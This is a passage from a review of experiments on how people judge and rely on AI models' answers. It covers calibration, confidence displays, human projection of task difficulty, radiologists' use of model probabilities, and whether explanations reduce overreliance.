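With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the models' own confidence separated them fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in calibration error between model and reader the calibration gap. The gap was large on the multiple-choice questions, where people were far too confident, but only about 0.02 on the trivia questions. On trivia, GPT-4o mini was mostly too cautious and its readers were often too confident, so they had similar calibration errors for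 different reasons.

The readers' overconfidence may come partly from how the researchers chose the questions. To cover every level of model confidence, they included many questions on which confidence was low. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions but 85% of the larger set they came from, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was about 50% accurate on both sets and whose readers had the largest calibration error.

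In a second experiment, people read that the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer, along with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a statement of certainty alone. But the long explanations didn't help them pick out the right answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty.

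People responded sensibly to the stated level of certainty. The last column of the table shows the results when the wording matched the model's confidence, so that a doubtful answer came with "I am not sure". The researchers simulated these results by keeping only the judgments from the second experiment where the wording happened to match, so no participant saw a full set of matched explanations. They also chose the cut-offs between the three levels that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average improvement across all the cut-offs they tried was a little more than half the improvement with the best ones. A further experiment with 81 people and less formulaic wording produced similar gains.

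### Why better-placed trust may not improve decisions

Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could recognize a doubtful answer but had no better one, and matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve their choices.

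Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found much the same with numerical confidence scores. Participants used census records to judge whether someone earned more than \$50,000 a year. Seeing the model's confidence led people to rely on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that better-placed trust improves decisions only if the person knows something that makes up for the model's errors.

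Experiments that make people answer at once leave out one of the main uses of a confidence figure, which is to show which answers are worth checking. This is clearest for yes-or-no questions. A calibrated model never assigns its own answer less than a 50% chance, because it would then have given the opposite answer. A user with no further information should therefore follow the model whether it is 60% or 95% confident. If she tosses a coin instead when it is 60% confident, her accuracy on those cases falls from 60% to 50%. The confidence figure should change her decision only if she knows something relevant or can find out more.

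Radiologists have information that a model lacks, but they may not combine it well with the model's predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with a model's probability for each condition, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some assessed the same patients in all four ways, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how the model's probabilities changed each radiologist's judgment. Most conditions had no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

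The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing radiologists its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved toward those probabilities. Their accuracy rose when the model was very confident and fell when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the model did not have, improved their accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the model's probabilities too little weight, and they treated those probabilities as independent of their own impressions, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose half of all patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist and a model each put the chance for one patient at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the radiologist treats the two estimates as independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%, which is too high because the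 evidence they share is counted twice.

- If their evidence is independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, and the correct probability is 94%.
- If both are responding to the same shadow on the image, the model adds nothing, and the correct probability is still 80%.
- A radiologist who assumes independence but gives the model half its proper weight multiplies her own odds by $\sqrt{4}$. She gets 8 to 1, or 89%.

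If the evidence is independent, 89% is closer to the correct figure than the 80% she would have given alone, but if it is shared, the model's advice has moved her further from the correct figure. The researchers show that giving a model too little weight can't by itself make its advice harmful, so the harm must come from ignoring the overlap in evidence, the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues analyze in theory.

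In the study's calculations, the best arrangement leaves most decisions to a radiologist alone or to the model alone, depending on the model's probability, and few to a radiologist who can see the model's figures. If radiologists combined those figures correctly with their own judgment, the best arrangement would have them use the figures in many more decisions. Training radiologists to allow for the evidence they share with the model might therefore be worthwhile, but the experiment did not test that.

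A user also has to know whether the confidence figures are accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*, found that people had trouble noticing poorly calibrated figures, and that these figures led to worse decisions. Telling people how well calibrated the model was helped them notice the problem, but they then relied too little on the poorly calibrated model, and their decisions did not improve. Simply distrusting such a model wastes information. In the earlier example, Model C's confidence of 0.80 was useful to anyone who knew it meant 0.20.

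### Expecting a model to find the same questions hard

A person who sees a model get one answer wrong has to decide what that implies about its other answers. When people judge another person, they have good reason to consider how hard the question was. Suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, a weak student solves 80% and 20%, and a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be either. If the student fails an easy problem, the chance that she is strong drops from 50% to 5%. If she fails a hard one, it drops only to 27%. Solving a hard problem raises the chance to 78%, while solving an easy one raises it only to 55%.

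Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI in the same way. They call this human projection, and describe the difficulty that a person thinks a task has for an AI as

$$\tilde\delta_{\text{AI}} = \lambda\,\delta_{\text{human}} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_{\text{AI}}$$

where $\delta_{\text{human}}$ and $\delta_{\text{AI}}$ are its true difficulties for people and for the AI, and $\lambda$ is the degree of projection. At $\lambda = 1$, the person assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI.

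Researchers took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right. Its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem, and it failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on ten problems each, and 222 others to predict the success of a randomly chosen person.

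People expected ChatGPT to be right 80% of the time on average, which was almost exactly correct. But they expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest. They overestimated it on problems most people could solve themselves and underestimated it on problems where most people would need help. For each additional ten percentage points of human difficulty, they lowered their expectations of ChatGPT by about three points and of another person by nearly seven.

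Participants also saw ChatGPT's result on another problem, then revised a prediction about a hard problem. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem raised expectations by about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one. They estimate that seeing it fail an easy problem lowered expectations by about five points more than seeing it fail a hard one.

These expectations were wrong for ChatGPT on this test but not necessarily unreasonable, since people couldn't have known in advance that its failures would be unrelated to difficulty. In LeGris and colleagues' study of colored-grid puzzles, the correlation between people's and models' success rates was about 0.3, so some projection would have helped there. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a bias. Someone who knows little about a model may do fairly well by starting from what she knows about people, and her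 error is only as large as the difference between people and the model.

### Using AI for everything or for nothing

Projection can also affect which tasks people give to an AI. Someone who believes in a single general ability will expect an AI that beats people at one kind of task to beat them at other kinds too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, given two kinds of task, a person who projects fully ends up using AI for both or for neither, even when using it for only one would be best and she has seen many results.

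To test this, they gave participants 60 problems, one at a time. For each, participants chose either an AI or a random person to solve it, then learned whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then made a final choice of who would solve ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. Using people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones would give 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using the AI on everything.

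For one group, the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other, it was a "black box", and the instructions avoided describing it in human terms. In the final choice, 34% of the Morgan group used the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

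These figures come from the second run of the experiment, which had only 117 participants. In the first run, with 309, people in the black-box group were less likely to use the AI for everything, but no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so in the second run they labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school". The evidence that a black-box presentation reduces overuse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads to good choices.

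A simpler explanation may be that the black-box group avoided full adoption because they thought less of the AI, rather than because they projected less. They expected less of it from the start and gave it fewer of the 60 problems. Two findings count against this explanation. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for initial expectations. And the black-box group's final beliefs about the AI's success on hard problems were unrelated to their beliefs about easy ones, as one would expect if they had stopped assuming a single ability.

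### Equally useless answers

Dreyfuss and Raux's other experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer in a collection that people have checked, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to the wrong question. A parent who asks which car seat brand to buy might get advice on where to install the seat, or on the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps her, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

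The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which two users had asked the same question in different words. A separate group of parents had rated both answers in each pair equally useless, but one mistake much more understandable than the other. The researchers then recruited 905 current or expecting parents, who all read the same three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half of them saw useless answers with the more understandable mistakes, and the rest saw the less understandable ones.

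The strange mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their ratings of trust by 75% more. At the end, each parent could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of parents after the understandable mistakes and 39% after the strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the parents who had seen understandable mistakes used the chatbot, compared with 1.3% of those who had seen strange ones. The difference in link choice is reliable, but the difference in use is based on only about 15 users in one group and six in the other.

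Both groups judged the same chatbot, so their differing average estimates of its accuracy could not both be right. The strange mistakes may also do less harm. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food will notice at once, but may take longer to realize that an answer about the wrong aspect of car seats is useless. People who abandon a chatbot over its most obvious mistakes may switch to one whose mistakes are harder to spot.

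This complicates Lipton's suggestion that a model may be trustworthy if it makes mistakes where people do. Here the answers were equally bad, but people were more willing to keep using the chatbot after human-like mistakes. Making a model's errors more human-like could therefore increase trust in it without making it more accurate.

### When the better model does worse

Expectations also determine which questions people give to a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, define a model's accuracy in use as

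$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x))$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of the questions given to model $f$ that are question $x$, and $t$ is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. An ordinary test uses the same mix of questions for every model. In use, the mix depends on what people think each model can do.

One example compares two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose there are 100 questions of each of the three types. The first model's user soon learns its limits and asks only the arithmetic questions, so all 100 answers are right. The second model's user sees it succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and asks all 300 questions. It gets 200 right, or 67%, although it is at least as good as the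 first model on every question.

The second user still gets 100 more right answers than the first. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses $L$ points, she scores $200 - 100L$ and the first user scores 100. She does worse only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as could easily happen in medicine.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 kinds of task to find out how people generalize. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change them. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates, and it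 achieved an AUROC of 0.81. BERT predicted that a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change people's expectations.

Some of the revisions were mistaken. For example, people who saw a model correctly track soccer players as they swapped positions became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem, which Llama 2, an open model, got wrong.

The researchers then scored eight models by how well their answers fitted people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest for users who required at least a 50% chance that an answer was right before relying on it, and for those who required 90%. For users who required 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

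This reversal is too small to support a firm conclusion. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are in answers that turn out to be wrong. The figures imply that people would give such answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, and that this chance would differ by only one or two percentage points between the best and worst models. BERT also predicted the expectations used in this comparison, and no participant chose questions for a model to answer. The calculus example shows that a better model can do worse in use. The data show that people sometimes generalize wrongly, but they are weak evidence that the mistake is large enough to reverse a ranking.

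In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) derive a similar reversal for a model that makes choices on a user's behalf. Suppose the user's loss from a choice is the square of its distance from what she would want, and a simple default gives her an average loss of 1. She finds it too much trouble to study the problem herself, and she notices only half of the distance between the model's choices and her preferences.

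| Model's distance from her preferences | Cost she expects | What she does | Cost she pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | $1.1^2 = 1.21$ | Uses the default | 1 |
| 1.8 | $0.9^2 = 0.81$ | Lets the model choose | $1.8^2 = 3.24$ |

The second model is closer to the user's preferences, but she does worse with it because she responds to the improvement by delegating too early. A user who correctly judged how far each model was from her preferences would keep the default with both.

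The models tested by Dreyfuss and Raux and by Vafa and colleagues are now old, and current models would probably solve nearly all of the school mathematics problems. The particular mismatch that Dreyfuss and Raux found may have disappeared as a result. But models still have surprising gaps. Someone who had seen only GPT-5.5's answers to hard science questions could badly misjudge how well it would count tangled loops in a picture, a task people find easy.

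### Small stakes and short sessions

Steyvers and colleagues paid participants a fixed \$5 or \$8, regardless of how good their estimates were. Their experiment measured what people believed about a model, but not whether they would risk acting on those beliefs. Dreyfuss and Raux paid for good decisions, but participants could earn only up to \$2 from the final choice between AI and people. If each right answer earned an equal share, someone who used the AI for everything earned about 12 cents less than they would have with the best choice. Some participants may not have thought it worth the effort to treat the two kinds of problem differently.

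Low pay is probably not the whole explanation. Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Enke and colleagues in which very large payments did little to correct people's mistakes in revising their beliefs. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues were doing familiar work and had incentives for accuracy, but they still combined evidence badly. However, no patient's treatment depended on their answers, and in a hospital they might have taken longer or asked a colleague.

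Short online experiments are good at isolating causes. When researchers randomly assign people to read long or short explanations, a difference in belief between the groups is strong evidence that length matters. They are much less informative about how often people wrongly rely on models in daily life, because the researchers choose the questions and decide how many answers will be wrong. Participants in the trivia experiments also could not look anything up, whereas people at work can check an important answer, though they may be too rushed to do so.

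### Whether experience corrects these expectations

In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, 45% of participants still did not make the best final choice with the AI called Morgan after seeing 60 results, even though the researchers had marked the two kinds of problem with different colors.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied such learning more closely. They asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of another player, either a person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems whose accuracy on each topic roughly matched that of the human players. Two-thirds of the participants learned the true scores after each set.

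Participants who received no feedback expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, but expected another person to get only 0.8 more. Feedback made estimates more accurate over the first four to six sets, and then estimates changed slowly. At the end, participants still estimated a high-scoring AI's score to be about 0.6 questions per set higher than that of an equally accurate person.

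To see whether people noticed strengths and weaknesses, the researchers used item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it describes what one participant thinks of another player. The expected score on problem set $j$ depends on

$$\theta_j = a_{\text{topic}(j)} - d_j$$

where $a$ is the ability that the participant sees in the player on that topic, and $d_j$ is how hard she thinks the set is for that player. This fitted people's estimates better than a version with a single ability for all topics, so people did learn something about where an AI was strong or weak.

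Participants did not learn enough, because they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's. After the first round with a low-scoring AI, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, although they had been underestimating it on mathematics and video games. By the last round, their estimates for the different topics were still too close together. This pattern resembles the single general ability in Dreyfuss and Raux's theory. But the 16 rounds gave participants feedback only four times on each topic, and they might have learned more with further practice.

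Everyday use of AI may not provide that practice. In January 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 people to make economic choices, such as how much of 100 tokens to bet or to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user in the same decisions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also tended to predict that the model would choose as they had. The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI did this substantially less or predicted more accurately.

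These decisions have no single right answer, so the experiment tested what people expect a model to do rather than whether they can foresee its mistakes. The comparison also relied on participants to report their own past use, and heavy users may differ from others in ways besides experience. Ordinary use often gives people little reason to learn how a model behaves on a particular kind of problem. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a summary gets no practice predicting how it would bet, and may never find out which of its factual claims were wrong. The workers in the Marvin game learned where the model failed because they saw the consequences of each decision and the failures followed a simple rule. A clinician gets much less feedback if she learns the true diagnosis for only some of her patients, often weeks later.

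## Experiments on whether explanations help people know when to rely on a model

An explanation of each answer might help a clinician see where a model fails without waiting for the true diagnosis. For instance, it could show that one answer rests on a shadow in the lung and another on a mark left by the scanner. Researchers test this by giving people a model's answers with and without explanations and recording which answers they follow. Whether explanations appear to help depends a good deal on which outcome the researchers measure.

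### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Suppose a user has to accept or reject each of a model's answers. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $h$ the share of right answers she accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers she accepts. The share of her judgments that are correct is

$$a\,h + (1-a)(1-f)$$

Suppose an explanation makes her ten percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Both $h$ and $f$ rise by 0.10, and her accuracy changes by $0.10\,(2a-1)$. Her accuracy rises by seven points if the model is right 85% of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls by four points if it is right 30% of the time. In all three cases, she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To show that an explanation improves her judgment, researchers must find that it widens the gap between $h$ and $f$.

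Raees and Papangelis describe two measures of reliance for people who answer before seeing the model's advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer, out of those where she starts out wrong and the model is right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps her answer, out of those where she starts out right and the model is wrong. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 13 reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance. If a study measures only overreliance, a warning that makes people reject all of the model's answers, including the correct ones, will appear to work.

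Ratings of trust are a weak substitute for either measure. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), 15 people played a loan-approval game with two models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. The study had fewer than four people per type of explanation, and it reports ratings rather than how often people followed good and bad recommendations. Participants were more accepting of the less accurate model when they could follow or question its reasoning. That makes the explanation look better on a trust questionnaire, but it may have led people to approve the wrong loans.

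Even ratings of something more specific than trust can be misleading. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked 200 people to predict the output of a program that classified the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but not how often people predicted it correctly. Making the program more random made people's predictions worse, but didn't make the program feel less predictable. Still, people who felt able to predict the program tended to predict it better, whereas people who trusted it more tended to predict it less well.

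### A model that people can read

If explanations must be faithful to be useful, they should help most when the model is simple enough to show in full. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose the apartments and set the weights so that the predictions were almost always the same in every version, so any difference in people's behavior came from how the model was presented.

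In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact model's weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were. They reported more confidence in their model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

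The researchers also included an apartment that the model would overprice. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added \$350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the model's weights had the information to spot the problem, but they corrected the price less than people who did not see them. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

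In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. This time, those who saw the weights corrected the model's error as well as anyone else. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and that thinking about each apartment beforehand had made them notice it. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message that pointed out the unusual combination and asked them to take it into account. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the weights again corrected the error less than those who didn't, but there was no clear difference among participants who got it.

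This fits the idea that the weights overloaded people with information, but the weights may also have made the high price seem reasonable. Someone who sees that each bathroom adds \$350,000 can see where the price came from, and a prompt to reconsider the bathrooms would counteract that effect too. Either way, the experiments are good evidence that seeing how a model works doesn't ensure that people notice its mistakes. They are weaker evidence about experts, since the participants were online workers paid a flat fee.

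The visible weights did help the researchers work out which apartments the model would get wrong. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern in a similar way, by taking time to study a readable model. Looking for faults in a model is a different task from judging 12 of its predictions in a row, and a display that helps with one may not help with the other.

### Explanations that raise agreement

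Many earlier studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that these studies used models much more accurate than the participants. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with a model's help, but the model was 87% accurate by itself. With such a model, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their scores.

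Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Each of the 1,626 participants either classified 50 beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words or phrases that favored an answer in the reviews and gave a short written argument for the test questions. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right and earned more for correct answers.

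People were more accurate with the model's help, but explanations brought no clear further improvement on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% accurate when the display also highlighted the words behind the answer. On beer reviews and test questions, explaining the model's answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely canceled out.

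The model's confidence may have left little room for explanations to improve decisions. In each set of reviews the model made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Suppose a reader of the beer reviews accepted the model's 25 more confident answers and ignored it on the rest. She would get 24 of the first group right and, at her usual accuracy of 82%, 20 or 21 of the others. She would therefore score about 89% without any explanation, the same as participants did. This assumes that the reviews she judged herself were no harder for people than the others, and nobody knows whether participants used this strategy.

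The researchers tried to improve the explanations by showing arguments for the two leading answers, by showing both arguments only when the model was unsure (adaptive explanations), and by having a person write the explanations. When the model was unsure, showing both arguments made people agree with it less often, as intended, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. People still liked these displays. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations written by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence.

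*To Trust or to Think* (2021) suggests that explanations raise agreement because people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is competent, without evaluating what it says. It proposes "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. The third apartment experiment did something similar by asking for estimates first. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few methods that improved appropriate reliance in the studies they reviewed. They list two common kinds of explanation, similar examples and the importance of each input, as having no effect.

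How well people do with a model also depends on which of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

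*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later analysis that adds new studies automatically, covers 420 papers and finds a similar pattern. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in studies that also tested the AI alone, the combinations fell short of the better party by 0.35. The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, so the difference between them is not good evidence that combinations have become worse. Both estimates average experiments with many designs and don't isolate the effect of explanations, but they show why comparing people given explanations with people working alone is too easy a test. A hospital would want to know whether explanations make the combination better than the same model without them, and better than leaving the decision to whichever party is stronger.

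### Explanations of language models' answers

Language models can explain any answer in fluent prose, including a wrong one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had to rely on such explanations because they could not easily check the answer. The participants were high school graduates with some background in science. They received mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

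Each participant saw eight problems, four with a right answer and four with a wrong one, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. A correct judgment earned 25 cents. Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw the model's full reasoning trace. A third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what most AI companies show their users. The remaining two groups saw explanations that a second model wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

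| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. Their figures don't support this well. Seeing the reasoning trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not raise their acceptance of wrong ones. People judged answers correctly 60.4% of the time with the trace, the same as with arguments on both sides. The one-sided argument comes closest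 to fitting the conclusion because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but it also raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14.

The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, does not support the conclusion either. It was highest for people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for those who saw the reasoning trace and 40.9% for those who saw arguments on both sides. The researchers attributed the first figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but all five groups came from the same population.

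The differences are also too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Even if the judgments were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 14 points between two groups, and judgments by the same person are probably not independent. With arguments on both sides, acceptance of wrong answers dropped from 54.2% to 46.9%, about half that difference. Arguments on both sides remain promising because that group accepted the smallest share of wrong answers and still accepted more right answers than the group with no explanation. But the experiment can't establish that they work better than a reasoning trace.

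Participants' own ratings are another reason for concern about traces. When people found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were correct. People most often rated the one-sided argument helpful (83%), though it was written by a different model that had no part in finding the answer. Feeling that one has understood the model is therefore poor evidence that its answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations are more convincing, which may be part of the reason, although the long traces were the least likely to be rated helpful.

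### Studies that found benefits

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how a case would have to differ for the model to give a different prediction. These explanations usually describe a single alternative, such as a house with ten more square meters, but the researchers' version gives a range of values for each feature. They had 236 people estimate house prices with a model's help. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw ranges, single alternatives or a score for the importance of each feature.

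People who saw ranges made better estimates than people who saw no explanation. The other two groups did not clearly improve, but the researchers also found no clear difference between the three kinds of explanation. Participants later chose between the model's estimate and their own for each house. Those who had seen ranges chose the model more often when the description of the house was complete. When the researchers hid three of its ten features, the groups no longer differed.

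Röber and colleagues describe these results as better understanding of the model and greater trust in it, but people could have produced the same results by simply deferring to the model. They generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the model, so an explanation that only moved them toward its prediction would have improved their estimates. In the most direct test of understanding, participants guessed what the model would predict for a new house, and those who had seen ranges did no better than the rest. To show that ranges help people judge when to rely on the model, the researchers would need to compare how often people chose it when its estimate was good and when it was poor.

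Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied eight specialists doing a task from their own profession, marking arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in overnight recordings of patients' brain waves, breathing and other signals. A model suggested where arousals had begun. For some patients, it also showed its confidence over time, its threshold for reporting an arousal, and charts of the signals that had most influenced each suggestion. Specialists worked with the model from the start or used it to review marks they had already made.

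The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of marks that are correct, and recall $R$, the share of true arousals that someone marked:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They then divided each specialist's score by the model's score on the same patient. When specialists used the model for review, this ratio was 0.90 with explanations and 0.69 without, an improvement of 30%. Explanations made no clear difference when specialists used the model from the start.

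The study doesn't show that explanations caused the full 30% improvement. Each condition used a different patient, who was the same for every specialist. The model scored 0.66 on the patient with explanations and 0.75 on the one without, and this difference accounts for more than half of the improvement in the ratio. The specialists' own average score rose from 0.52 to 0.59, or 13%, and even that could reflect a difference between the two patients. The explanations also came with confidence figures, which the plain suggestions lacked. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, everyone who had the model's help saw its confidence, and adding explanations brought no further improvement.

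The results also depend on which marks count as correct. Those scores used the marks of the clinical experts whose work was used to train the model, so a specialist could score better by copying the model. Kraft and colleagues also built a second standard from the marks that the participants and the original expert had made without help. By that standard, the average F1 stayed at 0.57 when specialists reviewed with the model. They found more of the true arousals (84%, up from 69%), but a smaller share of their marks were correct (44%, down from 51%). The researchers conclude that specialists generally could not tell the model's good suggestions from its bad ones. This task has no definitive answer key, and the experts agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce. The second standard also probably favors unaided work, since it includes the participants' own unaided marks.

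One specialist trusted the model too much despite long training and detailed explanations. The specialist said that the model marked 95% of arousals correctly, but only 35% of its suggestions were correct by the second standard and 62% by the standard it had learned from. After reviewing with the model, the specialist had missed one arousal instead of 20, but had 236 false alarms instead of 156. For another patient, where the model offered suggestions from the start without explanations, the specialist checked only the suggestions and finished in five minutes, compared with a typical 18. The resulting count of arousals was the most accurate of any participant's, because the model did well on that patient. That result would have encouraged the same reliance on the model that produced so many false alarms on other patients.

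### Whether cheap checking explains the difference

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that explanations don't have to make people more gullible. One hypothesis is that explanations help when they make the answer easier to check. Fok and Weld, whose work Palod and colleagues cite, also say most explanations fail because they don't let people verify the answer. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of thinking against what they stand to gain. For example, someone may carefully check an email to her boss but not a model's classification of a tweet's mood.

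The idea resembles the earlier rule for passing a case to a reviewer. Suppose a user thinks an answer has a chance $p$ of being wrong, a check would reveal a mistake with probability $d$, and catching the mistake would save her $L$. Checking is worth a cost of $k$ if

$$p\,d\,L > k$$

With $p = 20\%$, $d = 90\%$ and $L = \$10$, a check is worth up to \$1.80. If checking costs \$3, she will accept the answer unread, but an explanation that cuts the cost to \$1 makes a check worthwhile. But if the same explanation also persuades her that the answer has only a 5% chance of being wrong, a check is worth just 45 cents to her and she will skip it. Explanations can therefore reduce or increase overreliance, depending on whether they do more to lower the cost of checking or her suspicion of the answer.

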